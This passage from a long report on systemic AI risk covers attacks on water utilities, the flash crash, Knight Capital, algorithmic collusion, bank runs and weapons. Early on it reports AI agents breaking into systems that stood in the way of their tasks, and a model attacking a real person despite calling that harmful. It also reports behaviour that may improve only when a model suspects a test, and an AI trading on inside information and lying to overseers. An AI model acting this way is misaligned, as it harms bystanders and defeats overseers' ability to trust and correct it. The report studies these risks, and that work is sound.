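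Neither agent reached equipment that controls anything physical, so these are not infrastructure attacks like the water cases. They matter because they show that an attack can happen without anyone wanting it, contrary to the usual threat model. A hostile state picks targets for their political effect and may hold back for fear of retaliation. An agent pursuing a task may break into any system that is in its way, even in peacetime and in a friendly country, and threats of retaliation won't deter it. A small town's waterworks may be an unlikely target for Iranian intelligence, but that doesn't protect it from such an agent.

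In other ways an AI agent is easier to deal with than a state. The company running it can keep records of what it did and shut it down, and a government can fine the company or take it to court. These measures depend on the company noticing what happened and telling the victim, which took about three months in Australia's case.

Instructions may not be enough to prevent such incidents. When the institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may appear only when they suspect a test. Restricting what an agent can connect to is a more dependable safeguard, because it works whatever the agent believes about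 its situation.

### Attackers or defenders?

Danielsson's argument that an attacker needs only one weak point applies especially to infrastructure, because operators are slow to fix weak points. Thapa and colleagues point to old equipment, continuous operation and short windows for testing. A bank can restart a server overnight, but a water company that installs a faulty update may cut off a town's water. Some of its controllers are also so old that the manufacturer no longer issues updates for them.

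Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to turn a published flaw into a working script, and a utility installs the patch after 90 days. The utility is exposed for 60 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 89 days, an increase of almost half. For a utility that takes a year to install patches, it rises from 335 days to 364, an increase of less than a tenth. Faster attackers therefore make the smallest proportional difference to the utilities that patch most slowly. For them, the bigger change is that many more people can now exploit the flaws.

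Defenders may also benefit from AI, because they can use the same models and have legitimate access to the plant and its documents. Wieczorek pointed out that there may be only 12 units of a particular system in the world, too few for a security company to design a product for them, and that AI agents could make tailored protection affordable. AI could well favour defence for new controllers, whose manufacturers can repair flaws before sale, but a controller already running in a pumping station stays vulnerable until somebody installs the repair.

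In the short term, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders at small utilities with old, exposed equipment, and it may help defenders more at manufacturers and large companies with their own security staff. But most of the July attacks did not require a new flaw. The FBI advised operators to disconnect controllers from the open internet, set proper passwords, practise running the plant by hand, and turn the physical key switch on the controller, which can't be turned remotely, to the position that blocks changes to its program.

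### Rules, money and reporting

The US has binding cybersecurity standards for its main electricity grid but has failed to set comparable ones for water. Under President Biden, the EPA tried to require basic cybersecurity measures from water utilities, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Since then, federal guidance to utilities has been largely voluntary. After the July attacks, the National Association of Water Companies asked Congress to create a standards organisation for water modelled on NERC, the grid's standards body. Industries rarely ask for regulation, and the request suggests that the voluntary approach has gone badly.

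Meeting standards also costs money that small utilities don't have. Sabin's sources blamed federal cuts to cybersecurity and uncertainty over grants to states and towns. New York announced $9 million in grants to its water systems for security assessments and firewalls. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) proposed stronger defences at large utilities, hands-on help for small ones and federal support for both. Treating the two groups differently makes sense because a town with one part-time operator cannot comply with rules written for a city.

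A further British law, the pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would let ministers order regulated organisations to act when an imminent or live threat endangers national security (Envirotec, 2026). However, such an order might not have applied to the power plant if it really was too small to be a regulated operator.

Reporting is patchy in both countries. The FBI knew of incidents in seven states on 30 July, and within about a week the count was at least 12. The British public first learned of the power plant's shutdown from a newspaper, a month after it happened. Late reports are harmful when attackers reuse a method, because a warning from the first victim could protect the rest. The companies that build AI agents need a similar duty to report, since they may be the only ones who know an intrusion has happened.

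In the autumn of 2026, the White House, AI companies including Anthropic, and security organisations started programmes to give infrastructure operators resources or lower their costs. Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, set up a foundation for US utilities. It is too early to tell whether these efforts have prevented an attack. One effort, the Water Watch Center, has published a figure for its reach. It opened in August and had heard from more than 100 water systems in 26 states by late November, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026). That is fewer than one in a thousand of the country's roughly 152,000 public water systems, many of which are tiny.

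## How automated trading amplifies market shocks

Unlike a power failure, which spreads along particular lines, a fall in a share's price reaches everyone who owns it at once. Some owners then have to sell because of a rule, a lender or a computer model, and their sales push the price down further. This feedback loop is much older than computers, but automation makes it faster and can lead many sellers to follow the same rule.

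### The arithmetic of forced selling

Leverage is the ratio of an investor's total assets to the investor's own money. Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell without moving the price much. A fire sale is forced selling that lowers prices and so forces others to sell.

Suppose a fund holds $100 in shares, bought with $10 of its own money and $90 of borrowed money, and keeps its leverage at 10, perhaps because its lender insists. If the price falls by 2%, the shares are worth $98 and the fund still owes $90, so its own money is down to $8. At a leverage of 10, that supports only $80 in shares, so the fund has to sell $18 worth.

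How much further the price falls depends on liquidity. If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.1%, selling 18 lowers it by another 1.8%. The fund loses 1.44 on its remaining shares and has to sell about 13 more, then about 8, then about 4. By the time the selling stops, the price has fallen 6.4% and the fund is half its original size.

If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.2%, the second forced sale is about 26 units, larger than the first. If only one fund is selling, the spiral slows once it has little left to sell. By then the price is down 17% and the fund has lost over 90% of its own money. If other funds with borrowed money hold the same shares, the falling price can force them to sell too.

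The ratio of each forced sale to the one before is

(L − 1) × A × k

where L is the leverage, A is what the fund holds after the previous sale, and k is the fall in price per unit sold. It plays the same role as the reproduction number R in a cascade. Here it starts at 9 × 80 × 0.001 = 0.72 in the more liquid market and 1.44 in the less liquid one. With a leverage of 5, the same fund would start at 0.72 even in the less liquid market, which is why regulators care so much about borrowing.

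The example leaves out bargain hunters, who buy when prices fall and can stop the spiral. It also keeps k constant, but buyers tend to withdraw during a panic, so each sale moves the price more.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

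Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., buyers' standing orders for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen 55% since early morning. A mutual fund company then began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It set its program to target sales equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

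High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, probably bought the first batches. They soon began reselling them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. The program followed its users' instructions, but volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb.

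| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price drops another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
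| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

A second crisis hit individual shares just as the E-mini began to recover. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong or something terrible had happened. A significant number of firms then withdrew from the market. For some sell orders, the only bids left were "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expected to trade, and shares changed hands for a penny or for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

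Each firm had a good reason to stop trading, but when they all stopped, the market lost the buyers that everyone was relying on. The data centres in Virginia had a similar effect on the grid when they disconnected to protect their own equipment.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected that the mutual fund company made less than 5% of sales in the worst three and a half minutes and did more than half of its selling while the market was rising. These figures are compatible with the official timeline, in which the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. They show that other traders did most of the selling in those minutes, but not that they would have done so without the program. CME Group also had an interest in defending a customer's use of its market.

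In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade by account on the day of the crash and the three days before. As prices fell, high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the earlier days. They and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. In slides on the same data, Kirilenko concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash".

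These traders may still have amplified the crash, even though they behaved as usual and did not panic. On the three ordinary days, they made about 34% of all sales that accepted a buyer's standing offer, but 55% of such sales among the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step. They were often taking the last good offers just before the price moved, a habit that does little damage in a calm market but can speed up a fall in a thin one.

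Broken links between markets may also have contributed to the crash. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Bart Yueshen describes finding with Albert Menkveld that prices for the same shares had already drifted apart between exchanges before the crash. Traders who normally buy where a price is low and sell where it is high had stopped connecting the markets, so sellers could reach fewer buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen estimated that the large seller lost between $99 million and $230 million by selling at bad prices, and they consider it a victim of the crash.

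US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel. The CFTC alleged that his program put nearly $200 million of selling pressure on the market for more than two hours before the drop. In a 2016 settlement, Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders that day, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*.

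His admission establishes what he did but not how much it contributed to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They considered it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the official explanation, that a large, badly designed sale hit a market with few buyers and other algorithms passed the shock on. That explanation still seems the best one, but nobody can test it by rerunning the day without the mutual fund company's sale or Sarao's orders.

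### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an error in its own software. The SEC (2013) traced the error to 2005, when Knight moved a section of code and broke a function that it no longer meant to use but left in the system that sent orders to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some customer orders then triggered the broken function, which could not recognise when an order had been filled.

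The system therefore kept sending orders, more than 4 million in the first 45 minutes of trading, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It traded 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes.

Before the market opened, an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no check comparing the orders leaving its trading system with the orders entering it, a simple comparison that would have caught the fault within moments.

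The error disrupted the market, but Knight bore most of the loss and no spiral of forced sales followed. The case is important because it shows how little time people had to intervene. Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute, so even a fairly prompt human response would have been expensive.

Neither the mutual fund company's program nor Knight's was AI in the modern sense. Both followed simple fixed rules, did not learn from experience and could not read the news. The two cases are good evidence of the effects of speed, but we can infer little from them about how a system that forms its own judgement would trade.

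### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Most of the evidence on trading algorithms that learn comes from simulated markets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaces the well-informed speculators in a theoretical market with learning algorithms. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as a repeated version of economist Albert Kyle's 1985 trading game.

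In Kyle's game, informed traders know something about what an asset is worth, while other people trade for unrelated reasons. The price responds to everyone's combined orders, so an informed trader who buys too much reveals what they know. The informed traders earn most as a group if they all limit their trading, but each can gain by trading a little more than the others. The algorithms use Q-learning, which keeps a running score for each action in each situation and increasingly chooses the actions with the highest scores.

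The algorithms sustained profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored information, an unusual price showed that one algorithm had traded too much, and the others punished it by trading aggressively. In other conditions, the algorithms dropped bold strategies after a few unlucky results and seldom tried them again. They all came to trade cautiously in the same way, which turned out to be profitable.

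Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and that there was none in the Wharton experiment. He has a point about the word, and it matters to a prosecutor who has to prove an agreement, but other investors get worse prices whether or not the behavior is called collusion. The experiment concerns ordinary trading and does not show that such algorithms would cause a crash.

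The second mechanism, excessive withdrawal, is more worrying in a crisis. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested whether AI investors would take their money out of a fund early. Early withdrawals force the fund to sell assets, so staying becomes less attractive as more investors leave. When the fund's investment carried some risk of default, Q-learning investors withdrew too often, even when staying would have paid better. After a few bad outcomes from staying, they stopped choosing it, a pattern psychologists call the hot stove effect.

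Language models reasoned about average outcomes and largely avoided this mistake. But when the best choice depended on what other investors would do, models with identical instructions made different guesses, so some withdrew and others stayed. This made the outcome harder to predict, although a fund can survive a partial withdrawal more easily than a complete one. When each model received a slightly different private signal about the fund, their decisions became more consistent.

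### Less herding, but similar judgements

Language models also seem less likely than people to follow the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals. Participants received private hints about an asset's value and could see how others had traded. Hansen and Lee gave four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon nearly the same instructions.

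The models traded on their private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. In at most 9% of decisions, the models ignored that information because of what others had done, compared with about 20% for people. When they did, they usually traded against the trend.

This independence was not always wise, because other people's trades can contain useful information. When Hansen and Lee told the models how to maximise profit, they followed others in some cases where it was profitable, but still tended not to. The models were also sensitive to irrelevant details. They made very few rational decisions when a red signal meant that an asset was probably valuable and a green one meant that it probably wasn't.

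The result is encouraging about bubbles in which people buy because their neighbours are buying. It is much less informative about crashes in which everyone sells for the same reason, because each participant in the experiment had a private hint, while real trading systems often use the same news and prices. Hansen and Lee deliberately did not address this common-mode risk.

Work from 2026 suggests that correlated trading by AI models is a real problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) compared language models as traders and found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with multiple-choice questions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a prediction-market study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.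 The paper also uses measured decisions of language models in a simulated market to find how many agents it takes for correlated trading to cause a crash.

### Would AI make crises faster?

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that AI will probably make financial crises more intense because it reacts to shocks quickly. According to Anand and colleagues' summary of Danielsson and Uthemann's model, AI can make the shift from a stable market to a crisis more abrupt because it processes information better and faster than people and relies on common data sources.

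Better information can make selling more abrupt. Suppose investors sell a share if they estimate that it is worth less than 100, and its true value falls from 101 to 99. If their estimates are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 5, the proportion selling rises from 42% to 58%. If better models reduce the standard deviation to 0.5, the proportion rises from 2% to 98%. The better models prevent many needless sales at 101, but they lead almost all the investors to sell at once when the value falls to 99.

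The example assumes that investors sell at a fixed point, but in a real crisis they would also change their plans as they guessed what others would do. Speed makes the jump more dangerous, because a central bank may need hours to work out what is wrong and arrange support, and software can finish selling long before then.

The main counterargument is that varied models can steady a market, because some will buy when others sell. The flash crash supports this, since it ended when long-term investors stepped in to buy, as do the disagreements between language models that Anand and colleagues observed. But the kind of variety matters. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates AI systems that manage ordinary clients' savings, with automated risk checks that respond to falling prices. In the simulation, market-wide selling fell when the automated rules acted less in step, but not when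 the systems used models from different providers.

A rule to sell after a 10% loss produces the same order whichever trading model applies it, so varied models would probably help most if their owners also had different aims, deadlines and amounts of debt. A pension fund that can wait twenty years for its money is useful in a crash because it does not have to sell, whatever software it uses.

### What regulators can see

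There is little evidence from live markets. The Financial Stability Board cited a link between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, but that is only indirect evidence. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, found no study that measured herding among these agents in live trading, although economists have had suitable measures for decades. None of the studies it reviewed recorded coordination between agents at different firms in a live market.

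Regulators cannot yet tell whether AI is making markets more or less stable, and detailed trading records alone may not settle the question. Kirilenko and colleagues could follow every account in the E-mini market, but an account number does not show which model recommended a trade. Hansen and Lee also point out that traders may act alike only because they received similar information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* recommends that regulators test how correlated models are across all traders, which seems a better use of effort than certifying each model separately.

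### Safeguards, from the order to the whole market

A pre-trade limit checks an order before it reaches the exchange and can reject one that is too large or would take the firm over its total risk limit. US rules had required brokers to have such controls since 2010, but Knight had not connected the account that received the faulty trades to its automated limits. The rule was sound, but nobody had checked whether Knight's controls met it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that none of the academic AI trading designs it rated included the controls that market rules require.

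Limits on the size of single orders would not have stopped the mutual fund company in 2010, because its program sold in small amounts. A price limit would have stopped the sale or at least slowed it. The company had made a similar sale earlier, using people and several programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes in 2010. These limits also don't stop illegal orders of normal size. *AI and Financial Stability* (Danielsson, 2025) describes an AI whose users told it to obey all securities laws and maximise profit. When it received inside information, it used the information to trade and lied to its overseers.

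Price bands block trades too far from the recent price. They work well against absurd prices, such as the one cent somebody paid for an Accenture share during the flash crash, three minutes after the stock had traded at almost $40. US stock exchanges introduced moving bands in the years after the crash. These bands are not meant to prevent a long, steady fall, and they can't, because they follow the market.

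A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far too fast. The E-mini's circuit breaker paused trading for five seconds when a chain of automatic sell orders was about to push the price outside a range of six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction. The pause gave buyers time to arrive, and sellers no longer had to accept whatever offer was left.

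The timing is good evidence that the pause worked, and both the official report and CME Group credit it. Aldrich and colleagues were less sure. Delayed price reports had been spreading through the market, and the recovery also coincided with the data feed starting to label them as late. They could not rule out that the pause was necessary but not sufficient. The pause also covered only one market, and many individual shares traded at their worst prices after it ended.

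US exchanges responded with circuit breakers for single shares. The first version halted trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

Trading halts can also speed up selling, because investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, and their sales bring it closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January, the index reached the second limit within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. The authorities suspended the system that evening, after four days.

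Bad news might have pushed Chinese shares down 7% anyway, so this case does not prove that the halt caused the rush. But the two limits were close together, and traders who had not sold before the second was reached could not sell until the next day. A five-second pause gives traders much less reason to rush. AI traders may be better than people at predicting when a halt is near, which is another argument for short halts that don't lead to a long closure.

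A kill switch stops one firm's trading system altogether. US rules require controls that can halt a system when it behaves abnormally, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains. An automatic switch could have prevented most of Knight's loss, since its staff took 45 minutes to stop the system. Knight would still have held the shares it bought by mistake before the switch triggered.

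The automatic pauses of 2010 worked much like kill switches, and they made the crisis in individual shares worse because so many firms stopped at once. It would be better if a firm's switch responded to signs of its own errors, such as more orders going out than coming in, and exchanges dealt with market-wide falls by pausing everyone together. But a firm can't always tell its own errors from a market-wide fall. At 2:45 on the day of the flash crash, many traders stopped because they did not know whether their data were wrong or the prices were real.

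## Banks and payments: runs, cyberattacks and shared suppliers

A bank can fail even if all its borrowers pay on time, because it promises customers their money on demand but lends most of it out for years at a time. A loss of confidence is enough to bring it down, and so is a long failure of the computer systems customers use to reach their money.

### Why a sound bank can fail

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 and holds $20 in cash and $90 in loans. It can't demand early repayment of the loans, but it can sell them quickly for 80% of their value. If depositors withdraw $60, the bank pays out its cash and sells $50 of loans to raise the other $40. It now has $40 in loans and owes $40, so any further withdrawal would leave it owing more than it owns.

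A depositor who expects less than 60% of the money to be withdrawn can safely stay, while one who expects more should get out early. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, as the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983, so a false rumour can do as much damage as a real loss.

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. By comparison, customers of Washington Mutual withdrew less than $17 billion over ten days in 2008.

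Phone apps probably get too much blame for this speed. About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the $250,000 federal insurance limit, and many belonged to start-ups whose investors knew each other and told them to withdraw their money. A bank with the same app and millions of small, insured savers would probably have lost far less of its deposits.

### When software moves the savings

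AI agents with permission to move customers' money could weaken banks well before any panic. If the market interest rate is 4% and a bank pays 1% on $100 billion of deposits, its customers' inertia saves it $3 billion a year. Agents that looked for a better rate every night and moved the money would end that saving. Banks that rely on it to offset the low income from old loans would then be weaker when bad news arrived.

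In a run, agents would also cut the time people need to hear the news, decide and log in. Withdrawals that took a day in 2023 could take minutes and happen at night. If many agents used the same model, they might interpret an ambiguous headline the same way. A bank could cap transfers, but customers who expected a cap would hurry to withdraw before it took effect, much as traders hurry to trade before a trading halt.

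But an agent can also check that a balance is insured and leave it alone, or split a large balance between several banks so that all of it is insured. When Anand and colleagues tested language models as fund investors, the models largely avoided the needless withdrawals that simpler learning algorithms made. An agent's behaviour may depend a lot on its instructions. An agent told to keep savings within the insured limit has little reason to join a run, but one told to avoid any risk of loss might withdraw at the first rumour.

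### One flaw in many banks

A bank's own capital can usually absorb the loss from a theft. An attacker can threaten the whole financial system by finding a flaw in software that many banks use, or by breaking into a company that serves many of them. Banks that escaped the attack may cut their connections to the victims, so payments stop arriving. A bank waiting for those payments can run short of cash even though nobody attacked it, and customers whose cards don't work may start to lose confidence in their bank.

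Part of this sequence happened in India in July 2024, with no known role for AI. After a ransomware attack on C-Edge, a technology supplier, the operator of the national payment network disconnected the company. Customers of about 300 small banks lost access to payment services for roughly a day. These banks handled only about 0.5% of the country's payments, which is probably why the disruption did not spread further.

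The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes banks and payment systems as among the most heavily attacked and most interconnected parts of the economy. They also depend on long chains of commercial and open-source software. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) treats the "blast radius" of a breach, meaning how much damage it can cause and how far it can spread, as the main concern.

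AI makes it easier to find the initial flaw. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited, but reports that the available evidence consistently shows frontier models can discover large numbers of vulnerabilities, a significant proportion of them of high or critical severity. This is good evidence that models can find flaws, but weaker evidence on whether an attacker could use those flaws to stop payments at many banks on the same day.

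### The August 2026 letter and the response

Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports on a letter dated 28 August 2026 from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), to the G20 countries' finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and undermine confidence across the financial system, especially because a few suppliers serve so many firms. The economics may matter most, because cheaper attacks could make small banks worth targeting, as they could with unusual industrial controllers.

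In its summary of the letter, the FSB (2026) called the effect on cyber risk "the most immediate concern". The Next Web's headline, *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, goes further than that summary supports, because the quoted phrase comes from a passage about frontier AI and Bailey also warned about government debt, private credit and investors' growing use of borrowed money.

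Bailey asked governments to prioritize supporting the safe release of AI models. He told financial firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several firms or at a shared supplier, and to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). That means rebuilding them on empty machines, because a copy of an infected system may let the intruder back in.

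Authorities have responded mostly with guidance and plans. In October the FSB published 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI, including adding AI-related attacks to security tests and managing dependence on outside AI suppliers. John Schindler, the FSB's secretary general, described them as a flexible toolkit rather than minimum standards. The Bank of England will include frontier AI threats in its 2027 test of how well firms withstand disruption. It is also preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate during several cyber incidents at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). None of this yet shows that a bank would recover faster than in August.

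### Dependence on a few suppliers

The clearest figures on supplier concentration come from Britain. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses in finance, and foundation models (large general-purpose models) accounted for 17%. The three most commonly named cloud providers made up 73% of all the cloud providers that firms named, and the equivalent shares were 44% for model providers and 33% for data providers, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). The two authorities ran a fourth survey for 2026, so the 2024 shares are best treated as a baseline.

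These percentages measure how often firms named a supplier, so a supplier that runs a bank's payments counts the same as one that summarises its meetings. They may understate dependence on the cloud companies, because banks often use AI models through a cloud service. A bank could switch to another developer's model and still go offline when the same data centre fails.

On 20 October 2026 a Google Cloud failure in London disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at Revolut, a financial app, and services at several other institutions. The chair of the EU's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, used the outage as an example in *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech that the FSB published. Oversight can make a supplier better prepared but cannot rule out an outage, and British regulators had already been overseeing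 Google Cloud's services to finance for three months when this one happened.

### Which suppliers regulators oversee

For decades, regulators mostly dealt with technology suppliers through the banks that hired them. The EU and the UK now also oversee some suppliers directly.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), applied since January 2025 | Critical third parties regime, first used in July 2026 | Bank Service Company Act of 1962 |
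| Who names critical suppliers | Three EU financial regulators together | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice | No comparable public process |
| Suppliers named | 19 | 9 | No public list |
| AI model specialists among them | None | None | Not applicable |

The EU named its 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and can supervise them directly, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Regulators can inspect a supplier and fine it for refusing to cooperate, but their advice on how it should change is not strictly binding. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using the supplier, but this is hard to do when hundreds of banks depend on the same cloud. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators would have over American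 cloud companies.

British regulators can set binding rules for the suppliers that the Treasury names. A supplier must manage risks to its "systemic" services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. The rules cover only those services. The Treasury started with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November.

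In the US, federal agencies can examine the work a supplier does for a bank as if the bank did it itself. This power covers many companies, arguably including an AI developer that processes a bank's data under contract. But it is tied to a supplier's work for individual banks, so it is less suited to setting public duties for a supplier on the grounds that the whole financial system depends on it.

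AI developers are therefore eligible for designation in the EU and the UK, but neither has named a company that mainly develops models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are on both lists and sell access to AI models, though in the UK the oversight covers those models only if they form part of a systemic service. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The committee also accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected that accusation in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

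There is a reasonable case for waiting to designate a model's developer if banks can still carry out their critical functions without the model. Once many of them can't, the developer should be designated, however small it is. But designation would do little about the danger in Bailey's letter. Criminals can use a model to attack banks that have never bought anything from its developer, and laws on banks' suppliers don't govern which models a developer releases to the public.

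### Remedies for a run and for an outage

The oldest remedy for a run is for the central bank to lend cash against assets that a bank can't sell quickly, so the bank doesn't have to sell them for, say, 80 cents on the dollar. Banks have to prepare to borrow this way, though. The Federal Reserve's review found that Silicon Valley Bank had pledged little collateral for emergency loans and had not tested its borrowing arrangements in 2022. Governments also have gaps in their preparations. *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community* cites a Financial Stability Board review in which only four of 19 jurisdictions, not including the EU's Banking Union, fully met the international standard on public backstop funding for failing banks.

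Deposit insurance removes most people's reason to run, but it did little to prevent the run on Silicon Valley Bank, where so much of the money was uninsured. US authorities guaranteed all of its deposits two days after it closed. Insurance also doesn't help customers whose bank is offline, because it pays only when a bank fails.

Emergency lending can relieve only the cash shortage that an outage causes. In November 1985, a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from passing on government bonds and collecting payment for them, while it still had to pay for incoming bonds. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight. The loan kept the problem from spreading to other banks, but engineers still had to repair the software.

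A cyberattack that corrupts a bank's records is harder to handle than a run or an outage. The chair of the Single Resolution Board described a bank that is losing deposits while nobody can tell how much cash it has left. Its position may get worse while the authorities wait for reliable figures, but if they act at once they may close a bank that could have survived. Emergency lending is also difficult, because a central bank normally wants to know that the borrower is solvent and that its collateral exists.

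A backup supplier can keep a bank's services running during an outage. Form3, a payments company, runs its services on several clouds at once, so it does not have to start a backup after one fails. Replacing an AI model is harder because the new model may answer the same request differently, so the bank has to test it beforehand. The second supplier may also lack the computing capacity to take on hundreds of banks in the same hour. For some tasks, such as approving card payments, a simple set of fixed rules may be a better backup than another large model.

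Recovery tests show whether a bank can rebuild its systems and how long that takes. A bank that needs two days to recover can't prevent a crisis that develops in an afternoon, but it can keep the crisis from lasting a week. Joint exercises help with both outages and runs, because they prepare the bank, its supplier and the central bank to give the same explanation, which makes customers less likely to mistake an outage for insolvency. These exercises are the hardest remedy to evaluate, since participants may succeed only because the scenario was easy.

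### Measuring exposure to a model

Finance has better tools for systemic risk than the other domains because it has had so many crises. Central banks learned to lend in emergencies from the panics of the nineteenth century, bank failures in the Depression led the US to insure deposits, and the 2008 crisis led to tougher stress tests and better data on what large banks owe each other. Supervisors can estimate how much money would be lost if one bank defaulted.

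Dependence on AI models has no such common unit. Suppose 40 banks buy fraud-detection software from four vendors, and all four vendors use the same AI model. Each bank's records may show an ordinary contract with one of four competing vendors. If the model starts to reject genuine payments, all 40 banks have the same problem, and a supervisor could not have foreseen it from the amounts in any bank's accounts.

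Supplier records are improving. DORA requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors, and British firms will have to report more about their suppliers from 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). But a list of contracts doesn't necessarily show which version of a model a bank uses, which decisions it uses the model for, or how long it could manage without the model. A bank could measure that time, in hours, by switching the model off during a test.

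## Autonomous weapons: wrong targets and human control

Nobody can undo a missile strike, whereas a bank can refund a payment that its software wrongly blocked. Armed forces are starting to find targets with AI faster than their staff can check them. A faulty model also repeats the same mistake in every weapon or headquarters that uses it, so its errors spread further than those of one careless soldier.

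### Software that suggests targets and weapons that choose them

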